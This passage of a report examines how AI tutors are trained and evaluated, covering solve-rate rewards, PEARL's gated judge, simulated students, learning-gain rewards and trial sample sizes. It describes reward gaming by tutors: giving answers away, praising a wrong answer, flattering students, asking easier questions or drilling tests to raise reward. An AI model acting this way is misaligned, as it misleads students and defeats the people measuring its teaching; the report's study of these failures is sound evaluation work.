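| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| "Hard", λ = 1 | 12.6 | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% |
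| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

With no penalty, the tutor learned to give the answer away nine times out of ten, much as GPT Base did for the students in Turkey. A penalty of 0.75 removed most of this, and the student still solved far more problems than with the untrained tutor. LearnLM hardly ever gave answers away and got the highest marks for teaching style from a separate scoring model, but it barely raised the solve rate. Solve rate and teaching-style marks, both possible replacements for approval, can therefore rank tutors differently.

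### When a wrong answer gets through

The solve rate penalises encouragement without correction more directly than the other rewards discussed so far. If a tutor praises the wrong answer 2/5 and the student repeats it in all eight attempts, the solve rate is zero. The tutor can't raise it by asking an easier question, because the student is always tested on the original problem.

The judges add little protection. Under their instructions about style, the tutor's messages should be short, patient and natural, and the student should do most of the talking. Their instructions about giving answers away allow the tutor to correct mistakes but don't require it, so a friendly conversation that ended with the wrong answer could pass both.

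Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues show the danger with a conversation in which the tutor trained with λ = 0.75 praised a wrong answer. The problem describes someone who pressed the square root key on a calculator instead of the squaring key and got 9, and asks what the answer should have been. The square root of 81 is 9, so the number entered was 81 and the right answer is 81 squared, or 6,561. The tutor asked the student to work out 9 squared, then treated the result, 81, as the final answer. When the student repeated 81, the tutor replied, "Perfect, Sam! You've figured it out on your own."

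The researchers present this as a good example because the tutor guides the student without directly giving the answer. In their bad example, another model, DeepSeek-V3, works through the same problem itself and gets 6,561. If people who study tutoring can overlook a wrong answer in a pleasant conversation, a judge told to look at style can too. The solve rate would probably have exposed the error, since the tutor would have received zero reward if the student had answered 81 all eight times. But with λ at 0.75, the tutor also receives zero when it helps too much and the student solves the problem in 6 of 8 attempts, so praising a wrong answer is penalized no more than helping too much.

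Training also did little to improve the tutor's mistake correction on a separate benchmark. It scored 4% before training and between 4% and 7% afterwards, depending on λ. A model trained to imitate accepted conversations scored 10%.

### PEARL and its gate

In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to reward more of what good tutors do. A judge model reads each conversation between a tutor and a simulated student and scores it on eight dimensions, including emotional support. The table lists the eight dimensions and the marks out of 100 that a different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the tutor before and after training.

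| Dimension | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.7 | 88.6 |
| Not giving the answer away | 41.1 | 76.5 |
| Completing the lesson | 92.2 | 94.7 |
| Keeping explanations manageable | 72.3 | 86.9 |
| Guiding with questions | 73.1 | 77.3 |
| Prompting the student to reflect | 37.0 | 82.6 |
| Adapting to the student | 60.9 | 73.5 |
| Emotional support | 90.7 | 93.3 |

Rewarding emotional support could bring flattery back. PEARL limits this risk by setting all eight scores to zero if the judge decides that the tutor didn't complete the lesson. To complete a lesson, the tutor has to cover the necessary steps, deal with the student's mistakes and help her reach the right answer, so a tutor that praised 2/5 and moved on should fail. The definition of emotional support also helps, because it includes treating mistakes as chances to learn, which is hard to do without mentioning them.

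In principle, this is the best protection against encouragement without correction of any reward described here, but it depends on the judge. A lenient judge could call a lesson complete because it reached the right answer, even if one mistake along the way went unmentioned. Chang and colleagues tested most parts of their method by adding them one at a time, but they report no comparison with and without the gate, so its contribution is unknown.

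Once a conversation passes the gate, warmth can add a lot to its reward. The program compares eight conversations about the same problem. For each dimension, it subtracts the group's average from each conversation's score and divides by the group's standard deviation, then averages the results across dimensions. This stops the dimension with the widest spread from dominating the training, but it also makes small differences count as much as large ones. If one conversation scores 0.9 for emotional support and the other seven score 0.7, it gets the same bonus, about 2.6, as a conversation that scores 0.9 for accuracy when the other seven score 0.1. The program rounds scores to five levels, which removes only the smallest differences.

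PEARL's marks for emotional support rose by less than 3 points, so training doesn't seem to have made it flatter students. Experienced teachers also compared whole conversations without knowing which model had produced them. Counting each tie as half a win, they preferred PEARL to its untrained version 66% of the time. They preferred the general-purpose models GPT-5.1 (57%) and Gemini 3 Flash (59%) to PEARL. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models.

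Chang and colleagues also checked the judge that supplied the reward against teachers. It picked the same conversation as the teachers in 82% of 300 pairs, but in only 69% of the pairs where the two conversations were close in quality. Because the judge compared whole conversations, these figures don't show how often it detects a single uncorrected mistake. In earlier tests of tutors, judges disagreed most about replies that were kind but vague.

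### Simulated students who are seldom wrong

Simulated students are popular because they are cheap. One of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' training runs took about two days and cost roughly $400. It covered about 2,000 problems with eight conversations each, which works out to about 2.5 cents a conversation. No school could supply 16,000 real tutoring sessions at that price, and parents would not want their children taught by a tutor that was still being trained.

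The saving is worthwhile only if the simulated students make the kinds of mistakes that children make. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) checked this with real conversations between pupils and human tutors on Eedi. They stopped each conversation just before a pupil's message, had a model write the message and compared it with what the pupil had written. When the pupil had made a mistake, GPT-4.1, using instructions adapted from those that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues gave their simulated student, made the same mistake 2.2% of the time. Models trained on other pupils' messages did so 5 to 8% of the time. Even with a summary of how that pupil behaved in the conversation, GPT-4.1 did so only 19% of the time.

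This test is severe, because nobody could predict a child's exact mistake every time, and a tutor can learn from a plausible mistake that this pupil didn't happen to make. The more serious problem is that the models relying on instructions alone gave too many right answers. They also didn't sound like real pupils. When a tutor asked whether a pupil was happy to enter an answer, the pupil wrote "yes", while one model wrote a complete sentence with thanks and a dash.

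Chang and colleagues built a more elaborate simulated student. Their program tracks which skills the student has mastered and traits such as perseverance and attention, and uses both to plan each message. When experts were shown a pair of replies and asked which came from the real pupil, they were right 62% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Yet this student rarely gets things wrong either. Only 4.5% of its messages contained an incorrect attempt, though another 25% were partly right, and 1.7% showed a misconception. At six messages per conversation, that is about one misconception in every ten conversations.

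A tutor can't lose much reward for ignoring misconceptions that rarely come up. This weakens even a well-designed reward like PEARL's, because the gate matters only when there is a mistake to address. PEARL also scored well with two older simulated students, which suggests that it hadn't merely learned the quirks of its own simulated student. But those older students also showed misconceptions in under 2% of their messages. Developers could start more conversations from mistakes that real pupils have made, such as those in Eedi's records.

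### An exam with the lesson in view

The test at the end of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' conversations is also much easier than the tests children usually take. The student model answers the same problem it has just discussed, immediately and with the whole conversation still available to it.

Testing the student model without the conversation wouldn't fix this, because its weights don't change during the lesson and it would be exactly as good at the problem as before. It can't half remember an explanation or go back to an old habit a week later. This kind of simulated student can show whether a conversation contains enough information to solve the problem, but not whether a person would retain any of it. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a real measure of learning would be a later test on new problems.

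Simulated students are also unusually cooperative. This one is told that it will have a test at the end and that it is best to collaborate with the teacher. Chang and colleagues' student showed frustration or lost interest in 2.9% of its messages, and the two older simulated students never did. Training on such students does little to teach a tutor when a tenth question in a row will make a pupil give up. The human supervisors in the British trial of LearnLM had to watch for this.

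That trial also gives a rough idea of how well simulated results carry over to real pupils. With Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' simulated student, one version of LearnLM raised the solve rate by 4.3 percentage points and another by 1.5, less than the small untrained model did. With pupils in British schools, LearnLM did about as well as human tutors. The comparison is loose, because the versions of LearnLM may have differed and a person checked every message the pupils saw. But a developer relying on the simulation alone would probably have rejected LearnLM before any pupil used it. Scarlatos and colleagues recommend that developers test any educational AI tool thoroughly on real students, comparing groups with and without it, before schools adopt it widely.

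## Tutors judged by what real students learn

A developer can test real students, rather than simulated ones, before and after they use a tutor, then reward the tutor for the difference in their scores. Researchers tried this long before language models existed, with programs that chose between a few prepared moves.

In 1972 the psychologist Richard Atkinson described a program that taught German vocabulary. In his model, each word was unlearned, temporarily learned or permanently learned. Only permanently learned words, which Atkinson measured with a delayed test, counted toward the program's reward. The program always showed the word most likely to become permanently learned next. A word that a student knew at the end of the session but later forgot added nothing to the reward. It would have counted toward Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' solve rate, because their simulated student takes the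 test right after the conversation.

### A physics tutor trained on students' gains

*Do Micro-Level Tutorial Decisions Matter* (Chi, 2009) used learning gains to train Cordillera, a program that teaches physics through typed conversation. At many steps, Cordillera could either ask the student for the next part of the solution or state it, and at some steps it could either ask the student to justify an answer or skip the justification. *An evaluation of pedagogical tutorial tactics for a natural language tutoring system* (Chi, VanLehn and colleagues, 2011) notes that there had been little evidence that such choices affect learning when the content stays the same.

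The reward was the normalised learning gain, with test scores running from 0 to 1:

gain = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A student who goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has made half of her possible improvement, so her gain is 0.5. A student who goes from 0.8 to 0.9 also gets 0.5. The formula lets a program compare weak and strong students, but it exaggerates small changes near the top, so a student who falls from 0.9 to 0.8 gets −1.

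Chi first had 64 college students work through seven problems with a version of Cordillera that made about 305 random choices per student. Chi used these records to estimate which choices led to larger gains in which situations, and turned the estimates into rules. Students whose tutor followed these rules gained no more than those whose tutor chose at random. Chi then drew on both groups' records to make two opposite sets of rules, one meant to raise gains and the other to favour the choices that contributed least to them. In 2009, Chi randomly assigned 57 new students to one set or the other.

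| Version of Cordillera | Students | Score before | Score after | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices (2007) | 64 | 46% | 61% | 0.28 |
| First learned rules (2008) | 37 | 40% | 57% | 0.30 |
| Rules meant to raise gains (2009) | 29 | 48% | 73% | 0.49 |
| Rules meant to favour the least useful choices (2009) | 28 | 44% | 61% | 0.31 |

The two 2009 groups differed by about 1 SD, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. But one group's tutor was deliberately poor, which made a large difference easier to get. The better rules also led to better results than random choices, but the students who got random choices took part two years earlier, so that comparison wasn't randomised. The poor rules did no worse than random choices, perhaps because every version covered the same physics.

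Chi could not say why the better rules worked. Both 2009 versions asked for the next step 76% of the time, so the successful one was not more interactive. Chi also marked the 2009 tests and matched students' typed answers to ones the program could recognise, a job that six people had shared in the earlier studies. In a separate check, Chi's marking agreed closely with the previous marker's.

Cordillera's learned rules did not decide whether to leave an error uncorrected, so the experiment can't show that this reward teaches a tutor to correct. But it shows that results from about 100 students can improve a program's choice between two prepared moves. A language model can write any reply, so it would need far more data. *A Generalized Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Modeling Heterogeneous Student Pedagogical Strategies* notes that some modern training methods need hundreds of millions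 of interactions, while much of the research on tutors has used records from fewer than 3,000 students, sometimes without effective results.

### When learned rules beat the alternatives

By the end of 2018, researchers had run at least 41 experiments comparing teaching rules learned from student data with alternatives such as random choices or an expert's rules. In 21 of them, the learned rules did better than every alternative tested. In ten, there was no significant difference. In one, they did worse than rules based on a more sophisticated psychological model, whose settings had not been learned from data. Most of the others had mixed results or helped only the weaker students.

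The successes came mostly from simple material. Learned rules did best in 11 of 14 experiments on tasks such as foreign vocabulary, where knowing one word hardly affects learning the next and psychologists have good models of forgetting. They never beat all the alternatives when the program had to order topics that depend on one another, as in fractions. Two experiments with a fractions tutor found no benefit, although simulations had predicted one. In the second, the pupils differed from those in the earlier data and saw the problems in a different order.

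Weak comparisons account for some of the positive results. Of the experiments in which learned rules helped at least some students, 71% compared them only with random choices or with other learned rules that nobody had shown to work, versus 35% of the experiments that found no benefit. Only three of the 15 classroom experiments found a clear overall advantage, perhaps because pupils were also learning the material elsewhere.

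In a 2000 experiment, Beck and colleagues trained a tutor to minimise the time students spent on each problem, and it succeeded. But that reward is only a proxy for learning, because a tutor can reduce the time by choosing quick problems as well as by teaching well.

### OpenAI's trial of study mode

In 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT. It uses the same model with extra instructions to guide students and check their understanding. The company wrote these instructions with teachers and other experts. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports early results from a randomised trial with more than 300 college students.

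The students prepared for two exams, in neuroscience and microeconomics. One group used ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries switched off. The other two groups used slightly different versions of study mode for nominally 40 minutes before each exam, and swapped versions between subjects. OpenAI included everyone it had offered study mode in its results, even students who barely used it, which gives a realistic estimate of what happens when a college makes the tool available.

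In microeconomics, students with study mode scored about 15% higher on average than the other group. In neuroscience, the study mode groups did slightly better, but not by enough to rule out chance. Technical problems had reduced some students' study time.

The comparison with Google and YouTube leaves out ordinary ChatGPT, which many students would choose instead. The trial therefore can't show whether the teaching instructions helped or whether any competent chatbot would have done as well. OpenAI also says the important question is whether the gains last, which an exam after a short study session can't answer.

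### From measurement to training

The trial led OpenAI to develop the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite with the University of Tartu in Estonia and Stanford's SCALE Initiative. The suite, announced in March 2026, uses AI programs to find moments of learning in conversations, label features such as error correction, and grade how well each exchange went. Other programs track students over months to see, for instance, whether they keep trying when a problem is hard. The suite also includes standard tests of memory and critical thinking, and schools can add exam results.

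Labelling whether tutors correct errors could show how often they let a wrong answer like 2/5 pass. But the AI graders may be lenient, like the judges in EduFrameTrap, one of which passed kind, vague replies that human reviewers failed. The exams and standard tests are the only parts of the suite that don't rely on an AI to grade the conversation.

The largest test so far is in Estonia, where the national programme AI Leap covers 154 upper secondary schools and about 20,000 students. Apolitical's *AI Leap* describes an app based on ChatGPT that asks students who request an essay what it is for and whether they are short of time. The University of Tartu, Stanford and OpenAI are running a randomised trial that combines chat records with standardised tests. The organisers expected findings in 2026, but the first-year figures OpenAI published that November contained no learning results.

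Those figures included ratings from 182 respondents, who gave the app an average of 3.07 out of 5, according to PyTorchKR's *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of OpenAI's report. Its net promoter score, the percentage of people who would recommend it minus the percentage who would not, was −27.5. Yet students in an earlier pilot of about 900 liked being asked questions, according to Apolitical. The 182 may be an unusually annoyed minority. They may also be reacting to an app that won't write their essays, in which case training on their ratings would make it a worse tutor.

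OpenAI has not described training a model on any of these results, though it says the suite should help "improve models based on those outcomes". In Estonia, students' conversations can't be used to train the underlying model. The programme's staff test the app against 19 criteria written by educational psychologists, such as prompting students to catch their own mistakes, and adjust it when it falls short. These adjustments are based on experts' judgements rather than test scores.

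OpenAI also runs the Learning Lab, a network of outside researchers, teachers and students. SCALE Initiative's *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education* says that the network's findings should inform OpenAI's products, that the company calls the existing evidence "early and mixed", and that some of the network's questions may take years to answer. For now, people can read the learning results and decide what to change in the products. This is much slower than automatic training, but they may notice when a score has risen for a bad reason.

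### Why learning is a difficult reward

Learning takes time to measure. A company that waits for a year-end exam may have replaced its model by the time the results arrive. If it tests students immediately, it can reward explanations they will soon forget. Much of the evidence is also short-term. In its first review of research on AI in schools, Stanford SCALE found many such results, some from a single 20-minute session.

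It is also hard to tell which replies affected a student's score. Suppose a tutor sends a student 40 messages, one of which praises the wrong answer 2/5, and she does badly on a test a week later. A single score for the whole lesson counts equally against the praise and the other 39 messages, which may have been fine. A developer would need thousands of lessons to see that those containing the bad reply tend to end in lower scores.

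Chi reduced this problem by dividing the physics into 32 pieces of knowledge, such as the definition of kinetic energy. People labelled each of the program's choices with the pieces it involved, and experts did the same for the test questions. The reward for a choice about kinetic energy could then be based only on the questions about kinetic energy. For fractions, a developer could base the reward for replies about 2/5 on the student's later sums with different denominators and ignore how the student did on decimals.

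Rewarding a tutor for test scores encourages it to teach to the test. Chi gave the 2007 students the same questions before and after the lessons. This is reasonable in an experiment, but a tutor trained for years on the same questions would learn to drill students on them. The professors Carrell and West studied, whose students did well in the current course and worse in later ones, may have done something similar. Using new questions for every test would help, especially if some required students to use the idea in an unfamiliar way.

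Students' improvement can include learning that would have happened without the tutor. Suppose one tutor's students improve by 30 points and another's by 20. If the first group would have gained 28 points from ordinary lessons and the second only 10, the first tutor added 2 points and the second added 10. A reward based on raw improvement would favour the first tutor, even though the second helped more. It would also train a system that chooses its own exercises to pick topics the class is about to cover, since students would improve on those without its help.

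The bias can also make AI tutors look worse than they are. PyTorchKR mentions data from PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds, in which students who used chatbots for schoolwork scored about 20 points lower in science than those who didn't. Andreas Schleicher, director of education at the OECD, which runs PISA, cautions that this doesn't show chatbots caused the lower scores, since struggling students may be more likely to ask for help. Developers can solve both problems by randomly assigning students to tutors, as Chi did in 2009.

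### How many students a fair test needs

Even with random assignment, students' scores vary for many reasons unrelated to the tutor, including sleep, parents and luck. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80% power, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. For two equal groups, the number of students needed in each is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

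Here d is the true difference in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. Because the formula squares d, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many students.

| True difference | Students needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.75 SD | About 30 |
| 0.2 SD | About 390 |
| 0.07 SD | About 3,200 |
| 0.02 SD | About 39,000 |

Chi's groups of 28 and 29 were therefore big enough to detect only a very large effect. When a study that small finds a significant effect, it has often overestimated it, because a smaller estimate would not have been significant. In the study mode trial, three equal groups of about 100 would reliably reveal a difference of roughly a third of an SD between study mode and ordinary resources. OpenAI also adjusted for earlier quiz results, which made smaller differences detectable. Still, the neuroscience result is easily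 consistent with a gain of 0.1 or 0.2 SD.

The effect in the 0.07 SD row is close to the yearly gain of 0.06 SD in Tennessee, which came from a whole programme of exercises, videos and an AI tutor. Changing how the tutor answers one kind of mistake would presumably have a much smaller effect. With 6,400 students, a company could test one change with an effect of 0.07 SD or eight separate changes with effects of 0.2 SD each, but it would be very unlikely to detect an effect of 0.02 SD.

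Low use makes learning gains harder to detect. By March 2026, fewer than a fifth of the students in Estonia's programme were using the app each week. If a fifth of students use a tutor and gain 0.2 SD, the average gain among everyone offered it is 0.04 SD, and detecting that takes about 9,800 students in each group.

Adjusting for a pretest that has a correlation of 0.7 with the final test roughly halves the number of students needed. Assigning whole classes instead of individual students raises that number, because classmates share a teacher and tend to resemble one another. If classes have 25 students and a tenth of the variation in scores is between classes, the study needs about 1,300 students instead of 390.

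### Comparing the possible rewards

Developers could also reward calibration, meaning how closely a student's confidence matches her results. A common penalty is:

(confidence − result)²

The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a student is 90% sure of the wrong answer 2/5, the penalty is 0.81, and it falls to 0.09 if the tutor brings her confidence down to 30%. A tutor would therefore get a larger penalty for praising 2/5 than for making her doubt it. But a student who gets everything wrong and expects to has a penalty near zero, so a tutor could do well by convincing students that they are hopeless. Calibration is useful only alongside a measure of how much students get right.

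The table compares it with five other signals.

| Signal | Cost | Delay | How a tutor could raise it without teaching | Does it penalise leaving 2/5 uncorrected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' ratings | Almost none | Seconds | Flatter students or do the work for them | Rarely, since she thinks she was right |
| Time or messages | Almost none | Minutes to weeks | Keep the chat going | No |
| Experts' marks against a rubric | High with people, low with an AI judge | Seconds to days | Write what judges like to read | Only if the rubric asks about errors and the judge notices |
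| Next answer right | Low | About a minute | Ask something easier | Only if the next question needs the same skill |
| Delayed test without help | High | Weeks or months | Drill the test, or lose weak students before it | Yes, if it covers that skill |
| Calibration | Low | Seconds to weeks | Make students doubt everything | Yes, if she is confident in 2/5 |

The delayed test is the best measure of learning, but it is the least suited to everyday training because it is slow. A developer can train on a faster signal and occasionally use the delayed test to check that this signal still tracks learning. If a new version of the tutor earns more reward in training but its students do no better a month later than students with the old version, the developer should change the reward.

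The student's first attempt at a new problem of the same kind, with the tutor silent, is a good candidate for the fast signal. After a conversation about 1/2 + 1/3, ordinary software could set 1/4 + 1/5 and mark the answer. A student whose tutor had praised 2/5 would probably write 2/9. Because the software chooses the question, the tutor can't raise its score by asking something easy like 2 times 3. The attempt measures what the student knows a minute later, not next month, but it takes almost no effort to collect. In the fence experiment at Carnegie Mellon, the number of problems people got right on the first attempt predicted their test scores much better than their opinions of the feedback did.

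### What schools can ask for

Schools and governments can't run most of these experiments, but they can refuse weaker evidence. According to PyTorchKR, OpenAI tells governments that active accounts, usage and satisfaction do not show that students are learning, and recommends an independent evaluation that the supplier cannot veto. Because OpenAI is a supplier, buyers can usefully quote this advice when negotiating contracts. The contract could specify a comparison group, a test that students take without the tutor, and a date for publishing the results, whatever they are.

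Estonia's programme offers other terms to copy: written criteria for how the app should behave and a ban on training the model with students' conversations. AI Leap has also published an analysis of the programme's risks by the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics, which covers teaching practice and school culture as well as the software. The ban on training protects children's privacy, but it also prevents the company from training a tutor on what helped these students. As a compromise, a school might reasonably let researchers study the records and tell the company only the overall results.

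The UK Department for Education's product safety standards for generative AI address both flattery and giving answers too early. Schools should want both rules, but a tutor can follow them and still leave a mistake uncorrected. Suppose a pupil wrongly answers 2/5 to a fraction problem and the tutor replies, "Thanks for showing your working. Now try 3/4 + 1/8." This reply follows both rules, but the pupil still thinks 2/5 is right. A buyer could also require that pupils find out about every wrong answer by the end of the exercise, preferably from software that marks the answer separately from the chat.

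A teacher can also test a tutor in an afternoon by typing in common mistakes, insisting that some of them are right, and noting whether a pupil would know by the end that the answer was wrong. A tutor that passes 20 out of 20 attempts could still fail as often as 14% of the time, while one that passes 100 out of 100 would probably fail no more than about 3% of the time. The teacher should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model or its instructions.
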